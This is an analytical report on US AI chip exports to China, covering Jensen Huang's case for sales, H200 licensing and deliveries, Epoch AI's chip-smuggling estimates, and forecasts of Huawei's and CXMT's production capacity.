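Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, thinks China can get all the computing power it needs without American chips. He argues that selling to China therefore changes little about its AI, while refusing to sell hands the market to Huawei. People who expect a rapid gain and those who expect a slow one mostly disagree with him, because they think American chip sales would leave China with more computing power than it would otherwise have. Members of the Trump administration back Huang's argument, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), though Congress and the AI industry are divided over it. Nvidia also has a financial interest in selling to China, whose AI market Huang estimated in 2025 to be worth $50 billion.

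### Huang's argument

In May 2025 Huang told reporters in Taipei that the controls had been a failure. AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025) reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years, and that Huang said the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to speed up. By October he put the share at zero, according to Fortune (2025).

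Huang made the case most fully in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked whether Chinese labs with more chips might train something like Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. Huang answered that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a fairly ordinary amount of hardware, of a kind abundant in China. He said Huawei was shipping millions of chips, and China had enough electricity and empty data centres to make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many. He added that most advances in AI come from better algorithms, and that China has half the world's AI researchers. He concluded that China had "already reached that threshold and beyond".

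Patel replied that by some estimates China could produce only a tenth as much computing power as the United States, and that the heads of Chinese labs say they are short of it. Huang's point about electricity also weakens his argument. If China has powered data centres standing empty, it lacks chips and could put imported ones to use quickly. Huang also said that the United States has 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else. He almost certainly didn't mean that literally, but it doesn't fit with the idea that China already has plenty.

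When Patel pressed him, Huang partly conceded the point, saying "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He was now making a different claim, that older chips would help China without threatening the American lead. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made a similar point when he called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate on 3 December, Huang said America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. Both conditions could hold even if Chinese models improved a great deal. A chip's generation also matters less than it seems, because developers can make up for slower chips by buying more of them.

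### Good models from permitted chips

Huang's view has an academic forerunner in *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, November 2024), which called export controls centred on hardware futile. Its main example was Hunyuan-Large, an open model from the Chinese company Tencent that outperformed Meta's Llama 3.1 and other open models on several tests. Tencent wrote in its documentation that it had trained the model on H20s, which Nvidia could then sell to China freely. Tencent saved computing power with a design that uses only part of the model for each token. It stored many numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 and split the model across many chips so that it would fit in their memory. The paper also found Tencent projects that openly mentioned A100s and H100s, which the rules barred, though some of the A100s may have come from stockpiles.

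The example is weaker than the word "futile" suggests. Hunyuan-Large competed with open models, not the best closed ones. Google introduced the 16-bit format and Microsoft the software for splitting the model, so American labs could use both as well. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of an H100's performance, but it has only 15% of the arithmetic speed. Tencent would have needed nearly seven H20s to match one H100's arithmetic speed. The controls made training a good model more expensive but didn't prevent it, and many of their defenders would call that a success.

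### Keeping Chinese developers on American software

Huang's main positive reason for selling concerns CUDA, the software developers use to program Nvidia's chips. If Chinese researchers write for CUDA, their models will run best on Nvidia hardware. China publishes many of the world's open models, so companies in India, Africa or the Middle East that adopt them would have a reason to buy American chips too. If Chinese researchers have to write for Huawei's Ascend chips instead, they help Huawei improve its software, and its hardware may later spread abroad with Chinese models. Huang told Patel it would be "a horrible outcome" for America if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first.

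Patel doubted that anyone would stay locked in. Anthropic already runs its models on three companies' chips, and Tesla's and Apple's sales in China did not stop Chinese rivals from taking over those markets. Huang said computing is different. People can easily switch car brands, but replacing a computing platform takes so much work that most never do, as the long life of Intel's x86 processor design shows.

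DeepSeek has since done some of that work. According to 快科技's *出口管制埋下伏笔！黄仁勋离职前英伟达已遭遇国产芯片冲击* (2026), an article on Nvidia's losses to Chinese chipmakers, DeepSeek's models have supported Ascend as well as CUDA since V4. Huang can argue that unreliable American supplies pushed DeepSeek to add this support. But if a lab that is short of chips and money can support a second platform, CUDA's hold on larger companies is probably weaker than he thinks. Developers who have already done the work of switching will also still know how to use Ascend if Nvidia's sales resume.

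### Whether an Nvidia chip replaces a Huawei chip

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, complained that Huang wants it both ways: Nvidia's sales supposedly have no effect on China's access to computing power, yet they decide whether China stays on CUDA. The two claims are compatible if each Nvidia chip takes the place of a Chinese one. Suppose Chinese companies buy *N* H100-equivalents from Nvidia, and domestic chipmakers sell *d* × *N* fewer as a result. Then

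*China's net gain in computing power = (1 − d) × N*

Suppose Nvidia sells China 100,000 H100-equivalents, and *d* is the share of those sales that replace Chinese chips. If *d* is 0.9, Chinese chipmakers lose 90,000 in sales and China gains only 10,000. If *d* is 0.1, the figures are reversed. The more of these sales Nvidia takes from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, the less computing power China gains, so Huang's case holds only if *d* is close to one.

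The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that chip sales would have close to zero effect on China's own chip industry. Its report *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) assessed the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia was developing for China. As in its study of the H200, IFP's main reason is that Huawei cannot meet demand. Extra revenue would not change that, because Huawei is short of manufacturing equipment and high-bandwidth memory, which export controls also cover. Beijing could also reserve part of the market for domestic chips, much as it barred the American memory maker Micron from critical infrastructure in 2023.

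IFP estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. If smuggling continued at about its 2024 rate, the ratio would be about 12. If Washington approved the B30A and China bought the same share of Nvidia's chips as before the controls, the ratio would fall to about 4. All three scenarios use the same figure for Chinese production, which amounts to assuming that *d* is zero, so they can't be used as evidence that it is.

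The Asia Society, a policy organisation, went further in an early 2026 commentary, arguing that if Chinese companies can buy Nvidia chips, Huawei's scarce chips become available for export. That would help Huawei hardware spread abroad, which Huang wants to prevent. The commentary also rejects the idea that the controls made Beijing want its own chips, because China has pursued self-sufficiency in semiconductors since 2014. It cites estimates that advanced manufacturing costs SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, 40 to 50% more than it costs its Taiwanese rival TSMC, and that SMIC gets about a third as many usable chips from each batch.

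The shortage forced Zhipu to cap new sign-ups for its coding service at 20% of their earlier daily number. In these conditions *d* is probably low. It could rise later if Chinese factories catch up with demand and Nvidia's chips start to compete with chips that Huawei could deliver. Analysts at the Asia Society disagree about the policy. One of them, Paul Triolo, has called for lifting all controls on memory chips and restricting only the most advanced AI chips.

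### What Beijing did

In 2025 Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip. IFP thought the regulators might be promoting domestic chips or bargaining for the B30A, and predicted that such restrictions would soon end or narrow because China could not make enough chips itself. When the United States opened licensing for the H200 in January 2026, China approved some imports but attached limits meant to protect its push for self-reliance. AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reported in June that China had switched to encouraging domestic chips by the time Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang won permission to sell.

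Chinese companies still bought the chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At that rate, a year's sales would be about a fifth of Huang's $50 billion market. Nvidia stopped the shipments in November without giving a reason, during the 11 days between the announcement of Huang's resignation and his reinstatement.

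IFP's prediction has held up fairly well, though the change took most of a year. Beijing seems to let in chips when its own industry can't supply enough, and to limit them when they might take sales from Chinese chipmakers. If so, it will keep *d* low whatever Washington allows, and American sales will do Huawei little damage. But Beijing's caution is also some evidence for Huang's view, because a government that saw no threat to its chipmakers would have little reason to limit imports. As long as the limits last, legal chip imports are unlikely to surge, which also makes a capability jump less likely.

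The market figures are less informative than they look. 快科技 reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 55% in 2025 to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's rose from 20.3% to 28%. If these figures are right, Nvidia lost 21 percentage points and Huawei gained fewer than 8, so most of the lost share went to other companies. But the article gives no source for them. It also includes a forecast that domestic products will take nearly 90% of the market in 2026, which would require Nvidia's sales to collapse in the second half. Market shares also don't measure the total supply of computing power. Huawei's share would rise if Nvidia sold fewer chips, even if Huawei's own sales stayed flat.

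### Superintelligence and the H200

Selling advanced chips to China might add to its computing power and still do the United States little harm. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) argues that the danger of H200 sales depends on whether superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all cognitive tasks, is near. If it is near and requires the best chips, delaying China by a few years could give the United States a permanent advantage. If it isn't near, the controls protect only a temporary lead and cost American companies sales in the world's largest chip market.

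Brookings took the second view because, it wrote, AI scaling "seems to have hit a wall". It said that benchmark scores were improving only modestly and that leading models had become hard to tell apart, and it expected future progress to come from useful applications. It also doubted that the controls were working, because Zhipu had built GLM-5, a model with similar coding abilities, entirely on Chinese chips.

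The wall held for less than two months. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, which, according to Patel, had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system designed with unusual attention to security. Anthropic withheld the model from the public so that companies could fix the flaws first. AI continued to advance quickly for the rest of 2026.

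This doesn't prove that superintelligence is near, so it doesn't refute the conditional part of the Brookings argument. But imminent superintelligence and a harmless plateau aren't the only possibilities. Mythos is evidence that a model far short of superintelligence can be dangerous enough for a lead of a few months to matter, because defenders can use those months to repair their software. Huang answers that China already had enough hardware to train such a model, but this doesn't explain why Anthropic did so first.

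The failed premise also affects the size of a jump. If progress had really plateaued, Chinese labs would eventually catch up even without new chips, and extra computing power would gain them little. Because the frontier is moving quickly, they need more computing power just to keep the gap from growing, and a large delivery could help them much more.

### What this view predicts about a jump

If Huang is right that China already has enough computing power, imports of American chips should not produce a capability jump, and the halt in November 2026 should not widen the frontier gap. Domestic chipmakers should lose sales to Nvidia while it is selling and regain them when it stops. If IFP is right, domestic chipmakers will sell everything they can make in both cases, and China's total computing power will rise and fall with its imports.

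The chips that Nvidia sold between late July and late October 2026 allow a partial test of Huang's claim that China already had enough. If the companies that received them make a clear jump in capability during 2027, while similar Chinese companies that received none do not, that would be strong evidence against the claim. The absence of a jump would be much weaker evidence for it, because the shipments may have been too small or the buyers may have used the chips to serve customers. Even a jump would not settle the policy dispute, since Huang's stated condition is only that America stay ahead.

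## How many foreign chips reached China through relaxed rules and smuggling

The number of chips delivered in 2026 determines whether the shipments were large enough to matter. News reports often instead give the number Washington has licensed or Chinese companies have ordered, and either can be many times the number delivered.

### H20s and the ban of April 2025

Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025, according to Epoch AI's study of chip smuggling, *Diversion and resale* (2026). The study converts this to about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Because the H20 is slower at arithmetic than the H100, that amounts to about 1.5 million H20s.

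Smugglers replaced some of the lost supply. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips entered China illegally between April and July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 24,000 chips, more than half of them B200s, with the combined arithmetic speed of 44,000 H100s. That is about 15,000 H100-equivalents a month, close to what legal H20 sales had supplied. For serving users, though, the smuggled chips were a poor replacement, because together they had less than a fifth of the memory bandwidth of three months' supply of H20s.

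The United States lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, and demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall. But China then restricted H20 imports, and sales did not resume. Epoch AI could not tell whether smuggling picked up again. The relaxed rules brought hardly any chips into China, and much the same happened with the H200.

### A million H200s on paper

The January 2026 licensing rule capped H200 sales to China at half of what Nvidia sold in the United States, a limit analysts estimated at 890,000 to one million chips. Nvidia had to ship the chips from Taiwan through the United States, which charged a 25% tariff on them, according to Reuters. By May, Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company. If all ten had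 the same allowance, American licences covered about a million H200s.

For months, Nvidia exported almost no H200s to China. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

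Beijing was the main obstacle. In July the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators wanted the companies to keep their other H200s outside the mainland but allowed shipments to Hong Kong.

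AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each as of early November. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's import approval.

| Stage | H200s |
|---|---|
| US licences, if all ten buyers had the same allowance | up to about 1,000,000 |
| Beijing's possible total approvals, as reported in July | fewer than 200,000 |
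| Nvidia's sales from late July to late October, estimated from revenue | about 60,000–100,000 |
| Stock in Hong Kong in early November | about 600,000 |
| Deliveries to the mainland by early November | about 10,000 each to several companies |

The sales estimate starts from the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia reported for the quarter. In some of the smuggling cases Epoch AI collected, server makers charged about $25,000 per H100. In late 2025, an H200 server cost about $38,000 per chip on China's unofficial market. At those prices, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 60,000 to 100,000 chips.

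These sales fit the reported deliveries quite well, but not the stockpile in Hong Kong. If the $2.4 billion had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000. The chips can't have been there long either, since Kessler said in July that very few had reached Hong Kong. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sold, or other sellers may have brought them in. The 600,000 figure could also be wrong, as it comes from two unnamed people. It is much less certain than the revenue, but also more important, because 600,000 H200s would be by far the largest legal delivery of training chips to China under the controls.

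### After the shipments stopped

Nvidia's halt in November closed the legal route for new H200s, at least for a time, and Congress may soon restrict that route by law. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers moved in July to add three measures against China's chip access to the annual defence bill. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would try to stop buyers from redirecting legally exported chips to China. Members of both parties called for the act again when Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, according to *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (China Money Network, 2026).

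*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says this was the last approval the leaders of both chambers needed to include them in the defense bill. Another of the three measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series for at least 18 months. It would leave the H200 to case-by-case licensing, so it would have little effect on near-term legal deliveries, which depend mostly on Beijing and Nvidia. But if it becomes law this winter, it would rule out a sudden legal inflow of Blackwells until at least mid-2028.

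### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

Erich Grunewald, who had earlier co-written an estimate of chip smuggling, forecast that China would acquire computing power equivalent to about 320,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected legal H200s to supply about 60% of it and Huawei's Ascend chips about 25%. The rest would come from smuggled chips and from Ascends that manufacturers outside China had made illegally.

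At 2.3 H100-equivalents per B300, 60% of Grunewald's total is about 440,000 H200s. Nvidia appears to have sold between a seventh and a quarter that many. If he was right about every other source, H200s supplied only 17 to 26% of China's new computing power, and the total ended up near the bottom of his range.

The forecast is much closer if the chips in Hong Kong count as acquired, in which case H200s make up at least two-thirds of the total. Measured by computing power in use, though, the forecast was far too high, because Grunewald expected Beijing to let in far more H200s than it did. Washington licensed more than twice as many as he expected China to get.

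### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Smugglers don't report their sales, so Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China. One starts with diversion, when chips leave the legitimate supply chain outside China, and the other starts with the dealers who resell them inside China. Almost every smuggled chip must pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

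For diversion, Epoch AI listed the cases from 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors or journalists had made public, leaving out attempts known to have failed. Together the cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of them account for almost nine-tenths of this computing power:

- American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, equal to about 141,000 H100s. They state explicitly only that $510 million worth reached China, though other parts of the indictment suggest that they believe most of the chips did.
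- Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's count of the company's sites found only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 are equal to about 111,000 H100s.

No court has established where the Megaspeed chips went. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and Megaspeed says it is cooperating and has hired a law firm to take a full inventory, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Epoch AI's estimates of how much reached China range from none to all of the 50,000 Megaspeed chips, and from half to all of the $2.5 billion for Supermicro.

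Epoch AI then corrects for false reports and for smuggling that nobody noticed. In simplified form:

*smuggled total = chips in known cases that probably reached China × accuracy of the reports ÷ share of smuggling that came to light*

Adding the middle of Epoch AI's range for each big case to the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's central guesses are that the reports are 80% accurate and that a quarter of all smuggling came to light, which makes the total 190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25, or about 610,000. The full calculation is a simulation that repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and computes the total. The median total is about 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

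Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about the share of smuggled chips that was detected, which is also the figure with the least evidence behind it. A detection rate of 80% lowers the rough calculation to 190,000, and a rate of 10% raises it to 1.5 million. Epoch AI's central guess of 25% draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators catch roughly 25 to 33% of cases. Epoch AI argues that the rate should be higher than for some other illegal trade, because catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier deliveries. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish a specific rate. Epoch AI gives the upper limit for the detection rate as 80% in its main text and 60% in a note.

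The total also depends a good deal on where Megaspeed's missing chips went. In the same rough calculation, it falls to about 435,000 if all of them turn up outside China and rises to about 790,000 if all of them went there. Outsiders could therefore learn more from the company's inventory than from several new smuggling cases.

### The dealers inside China

Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so dealers advertise and reporters can count the dealers. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Some sold dozens of chips a month, and one described a single order for 2,000.

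Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. The geometric midpoints of these ranges, about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, give a total of about 120,000 chips. The simulated average is higher because a few very large dealers can outsell many small ones. For 2025, Epoch AI widens the range to 20 to 200 dealers because reporters published fewer counts that year. It also allows for larger dealers during the H20 ban, when one reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips.

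Some companies arrange their own smuggling instead of buying from dealers. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, so it raises its total to about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to diversion. Its combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total computing power. The estimate excludes chips abroad that Chinese companies rent. A November 2026 rule has since restricted such rentals, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026).

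The combined range is probably too narrow. Its low end, 290,000, is higher than the low end of either estimate, because a low draw from one is usually averaged with a higher draw from the other. Averaging reduces uncertainty in this way only if the two estimates go wrong for different reasons. But several brokers appear in both sets of cases, and both estimates depend heavily on what a few journalists found. Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the true figure is above 300,000, which is hard to reconcile with a diversion estimate whose low end is 180,000.

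### Comparison with earlier estimates

In an earlier report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated how many chips were smuggled in 2024. In April 2025, Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk used that estimate to project smuggling in 2025. Epoch AI compares its own results with both. Figures in the table are in thousands, with 90% ranges in brackets.

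| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, CNAS and ChinaTalk | 136 (17–772) | 216 (123–388) | 378 (191–1,012) |
| Chips, Epoch AI | 169 (66–440) | 280 (110–751) | 466 (211–1,086) |
| H100-equivalents, CNAS and ChinaTalk | 103 (13–599) | 312 (176–565) | 452 (194–1,300) |
| H100-equivalents, Epoch AI | 159 (64–419) | 480 (189–1,289) | 663 (294–1,593) |

The CNAS figures are for 2024 and the ChinaTalk figures are for 2025. The medians for the two years do not add up exactly to the median for both years combined, because the distributions are skewed.

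For 2024 and 2025 combined, Epoch AI counts 23% more chips than CNAS but 47% more computing power, because it assumes a more powerful mix of chips. For 2024 it assumes that 83% of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s and the rest older A100s, while CNAS assumed about 67%. For 2025 it assumes that about half were Blackwells, each of which counts as more than two H100s. The 2025 assumption has good support, since the Financial Times found that the B200 was the most sought-after smuggled chip in mid-2025, and the Supermicro indictment describes diversions of B200s from April.

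The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its method for counting dealers from CNAS, including the assumed sales per dealer. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three would be wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI's list of diversion cases is the only large body of separate evidence, and it depends mainly on the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases.

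### Which route delivered the most

Smuggling probably brought China more computing power, measured by arithmetic speed, than all its legal H20 imports. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is 660,000 H100-equivalents, three times the H20 total of 220,000, and even the low end of its range exceeds that total. The comparison excludes the A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold before October 2023.

The ranking reverses for memory bandwidth. China imported about 1.5 million H20s, while Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 466,000. Even if all the smuggled chips had been B200s, which read their memory twice as fast as H20s, the H20s would have had more total memory bandwidth. Smuggling therefore helped more with training, while the H20s helped more with serving users. However, some of the smuggled computing power may have been hard to use for large training runs, because many dealers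 sold chips a few dozen or a few hundred at a time.

No comparable estimate of smuggling exists for 2026. Smuggling would have had to shrink by about four-fifths or more from Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 to match legal H200 sales in 2026. A drop that large is possible, because investigators have disrupted several large operations. The US government says it has charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, Evertiq reports. Prices also suggest a shortage. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. Growing demand could explain much of that rise even if smugglers were bringing in as many chips as before, but a large influx of smuggled chips would have pushed prices down.

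### Whether any inflow was sudden

The largest known increase came in 2025, when smuggled computing power roughly tripled from the year before, to about 480,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly a quarter of the roughly 2 million that Epoch AI's figures imply China had at the end of the year. Nobody knows how sudden the increase was, because Epoch AI's quarterly figures rely on assumptions about how to divide annual totals. Smuggling certainly grew fast during the H20 ban, but the known part of that growth mostly replaced computing power that China had just lost.

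The H200s that Nvidia sold between July and October 2026 would have added 3 to 5% to China's end-of-2025 stock, far too little for a national capability jump. The effect on a single company could be much larger. A delivery of 10,000 H200s would increase DeepSeek's stock, equivalent to about 20,000 H-series chips, by about half, though no report confirms that it received one.

A larger inflow could still follow quickly. If the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong exist and Beijing lets them in, they could add up to 30% to the end-of-2025 stock as soon as companies install them. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that meets the export rules. The 2023 rule's general threshold limits a card to at most 30% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so the whole order could supply up to 900,000 H100-equivalents. But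 the companies may not receive these cards, as Beijing has blocked purchases of weakened Nvidia chips before.

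## How fast Chinese factories could add computing power

Chinese factories probably added far more computing power in 2026 than legal imports did. Epoch AI estimated in a 2026 report that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, equal to 880,000 H100s in arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H200 sales from July to October come to roughly a tenth of that. Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI computing power, so the national total would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than half of what China had at the end of 2025. Grunewald's forecast implied fewer than 200,000 H100-equivalents from Ascend chips, so at least one of the two estimates is far off.

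However, about two-fifths of Huawei's total depends on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. How fast output can grow depends on what replaces that memory.

### From wafer to finished chip

One factory makes an AI chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Another makes memory dies and stacks them into HBM. A packaging company then mounts both on a base with very dense wiring. The scarcest part sets the output:

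*finished chips = the smallest of (logic dies ÷ dies per chip), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and packaging capacity*

Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, needs two logic dies and eight memory stacks.

SMIC makes logic dies without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most precise way to print circuits on silicon. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and riskier. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the one Nvidia uses for Rubin, the successor to Blackwell.

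A single defect can ruin a die, and larger dies are more likely to contain one. Epoch AI calculates that a defect density that left 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips usable would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies usable. By the same arithmetic, shrinking a die from 665 to 400 square millimetres raises the usable share from about 18% to 35%. Huawei made roughly that change between the 910C and its successor, the Ascend 950. The smaller die probably explains why the Ascend 950 has only half an H100's arithmetic speed, which on paper is less than the 910C's.

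Even so, SMIC's capacity is not the tightest constraint. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) projected that SMIC's advanced capacity would be 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. That would be enough for tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if SMIC made nothing else. Huawei had also obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC through intermediaries, in violation of the export controls. It relied on those dies through 2024 and 2025, and Patel and colleagues expected them to run out by mid-2026. Packaging is a relative strength because Chinese companies have packaged chips for foreign chipmakers for decades.

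AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Before American controls on HBM took effect at the end of 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* reports that they bought 7 million of these stacks from Samsung in the final month before the controls. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, after which Huawei will depend on smugglers and on CXMT, China's largest memory maker.

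CXMT makes plenty of ordinary memory but very little HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that 35% of its HBM dies are usable and that 70% of those survive stacking and packaging, for an overall yield of about 25%. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports a yield of 20 to 30% for CXMT's newest version, HBM3E, compared with around 70% at South Korea's SK Hynix. CXMT also has little commercial reason to expand HBM production quickly. A wafer of ordinary memory holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and earns a higher margin, and CXMT's stock-market listing prospectus doesn't mention HBM.

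### Forecasts of Huawei's output

Epoch AI starts from the wafers CXMT will devote to HBM each month: 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It assumes Huawei gets 75% of the resulting memory in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It adds XMC's HBM output, which it assumes is a tenth of CXMT's. It allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip, so wafers started in August count towards the next year's output.

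For 2026, Epoch AI counts three kinds of Ascend:

- 750,000 of the 950PR, which probably uses a slower memory like that in phones and laptops instead of HBM
- 430,000 of the older 910C, with stockpiled or smuggled HBM
- 320,000 of the 950DT, three-quarters of them with Chinese HBM and the rest with smuggled HBM

Nvidia's output in 2026 is 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's is under 4% of that, or at most 6% at the upper end of the uncertainty range. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year.

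The 1% figure leaves out the 950PR, which needs no HBM. If Huawei kept making 750,000 of those a year, its 2028 output would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, still under 2% of Nvidia's. However, the 2026 estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM now looks too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it ships.

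McGuire published two forecasts in December 2025. In the median forecast, Huawei makes one million chips in 2026 and two million in 2027. The high forecast doubles both figures. The table converts his chip counts to H100-equivalents, counting each 910C as 0.76 and each 950 as 0.5.

| Forecast | Chips | H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, 2026, median | 1 million | 630,000 | under 3% |
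| Epoch AI, 2026, all memory sources | 1.5 million | 880,000 | under 4% |
| McGuire, 2026, high | 2 million | 1.3 million | about 4% |
| McGuire, 2027, high | 4 million | 2 million | about 2% |
| Epoch AI, 2028, Chinese HBM only | – | about 1 million | about 1% |
| Epoch AI, 2030, optimistic | – | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

McGuire's high forecast, which he meant to be extreme, was 800,000 chips for 2025, a figure he described as double the highest public estimates. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 that year, and Patel and colleagues had already estimated 805,000. The high forecast may therefore be the more realistic one for chip numbers. Using it barely changes the comparison with Nvidia, however, because Nvidia's chips are improving much faster. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, up from about 7 times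 in 2026.

In its optimistic case for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies process two million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Epoch calls the calculation rough, and the performance of Huawei's 2030 chip is a guess. But the 12 million H100-equivalents China would gain that year are six times its total at the end of 2025, and a country can gain that much computing power while remaining far behind Nvidia.

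### What could raise output suddenly

A breakthrough in memory production is the most obvious way Chinese factories could add computing power quickly. Epoch AI notes that its timing assumptions cut the 2026 figure for chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, so running 30,000 wafers a month for a full year would support nearly a million 950DTs, or about 480,000 H100-equivalents. If the model's yield is close to 25%, matching SK Hynix's 70% would raise that to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The extra 900,000 would add about 75,000 a month, or only 2 to 3% of China's total stock, which is probably already above 3 million.

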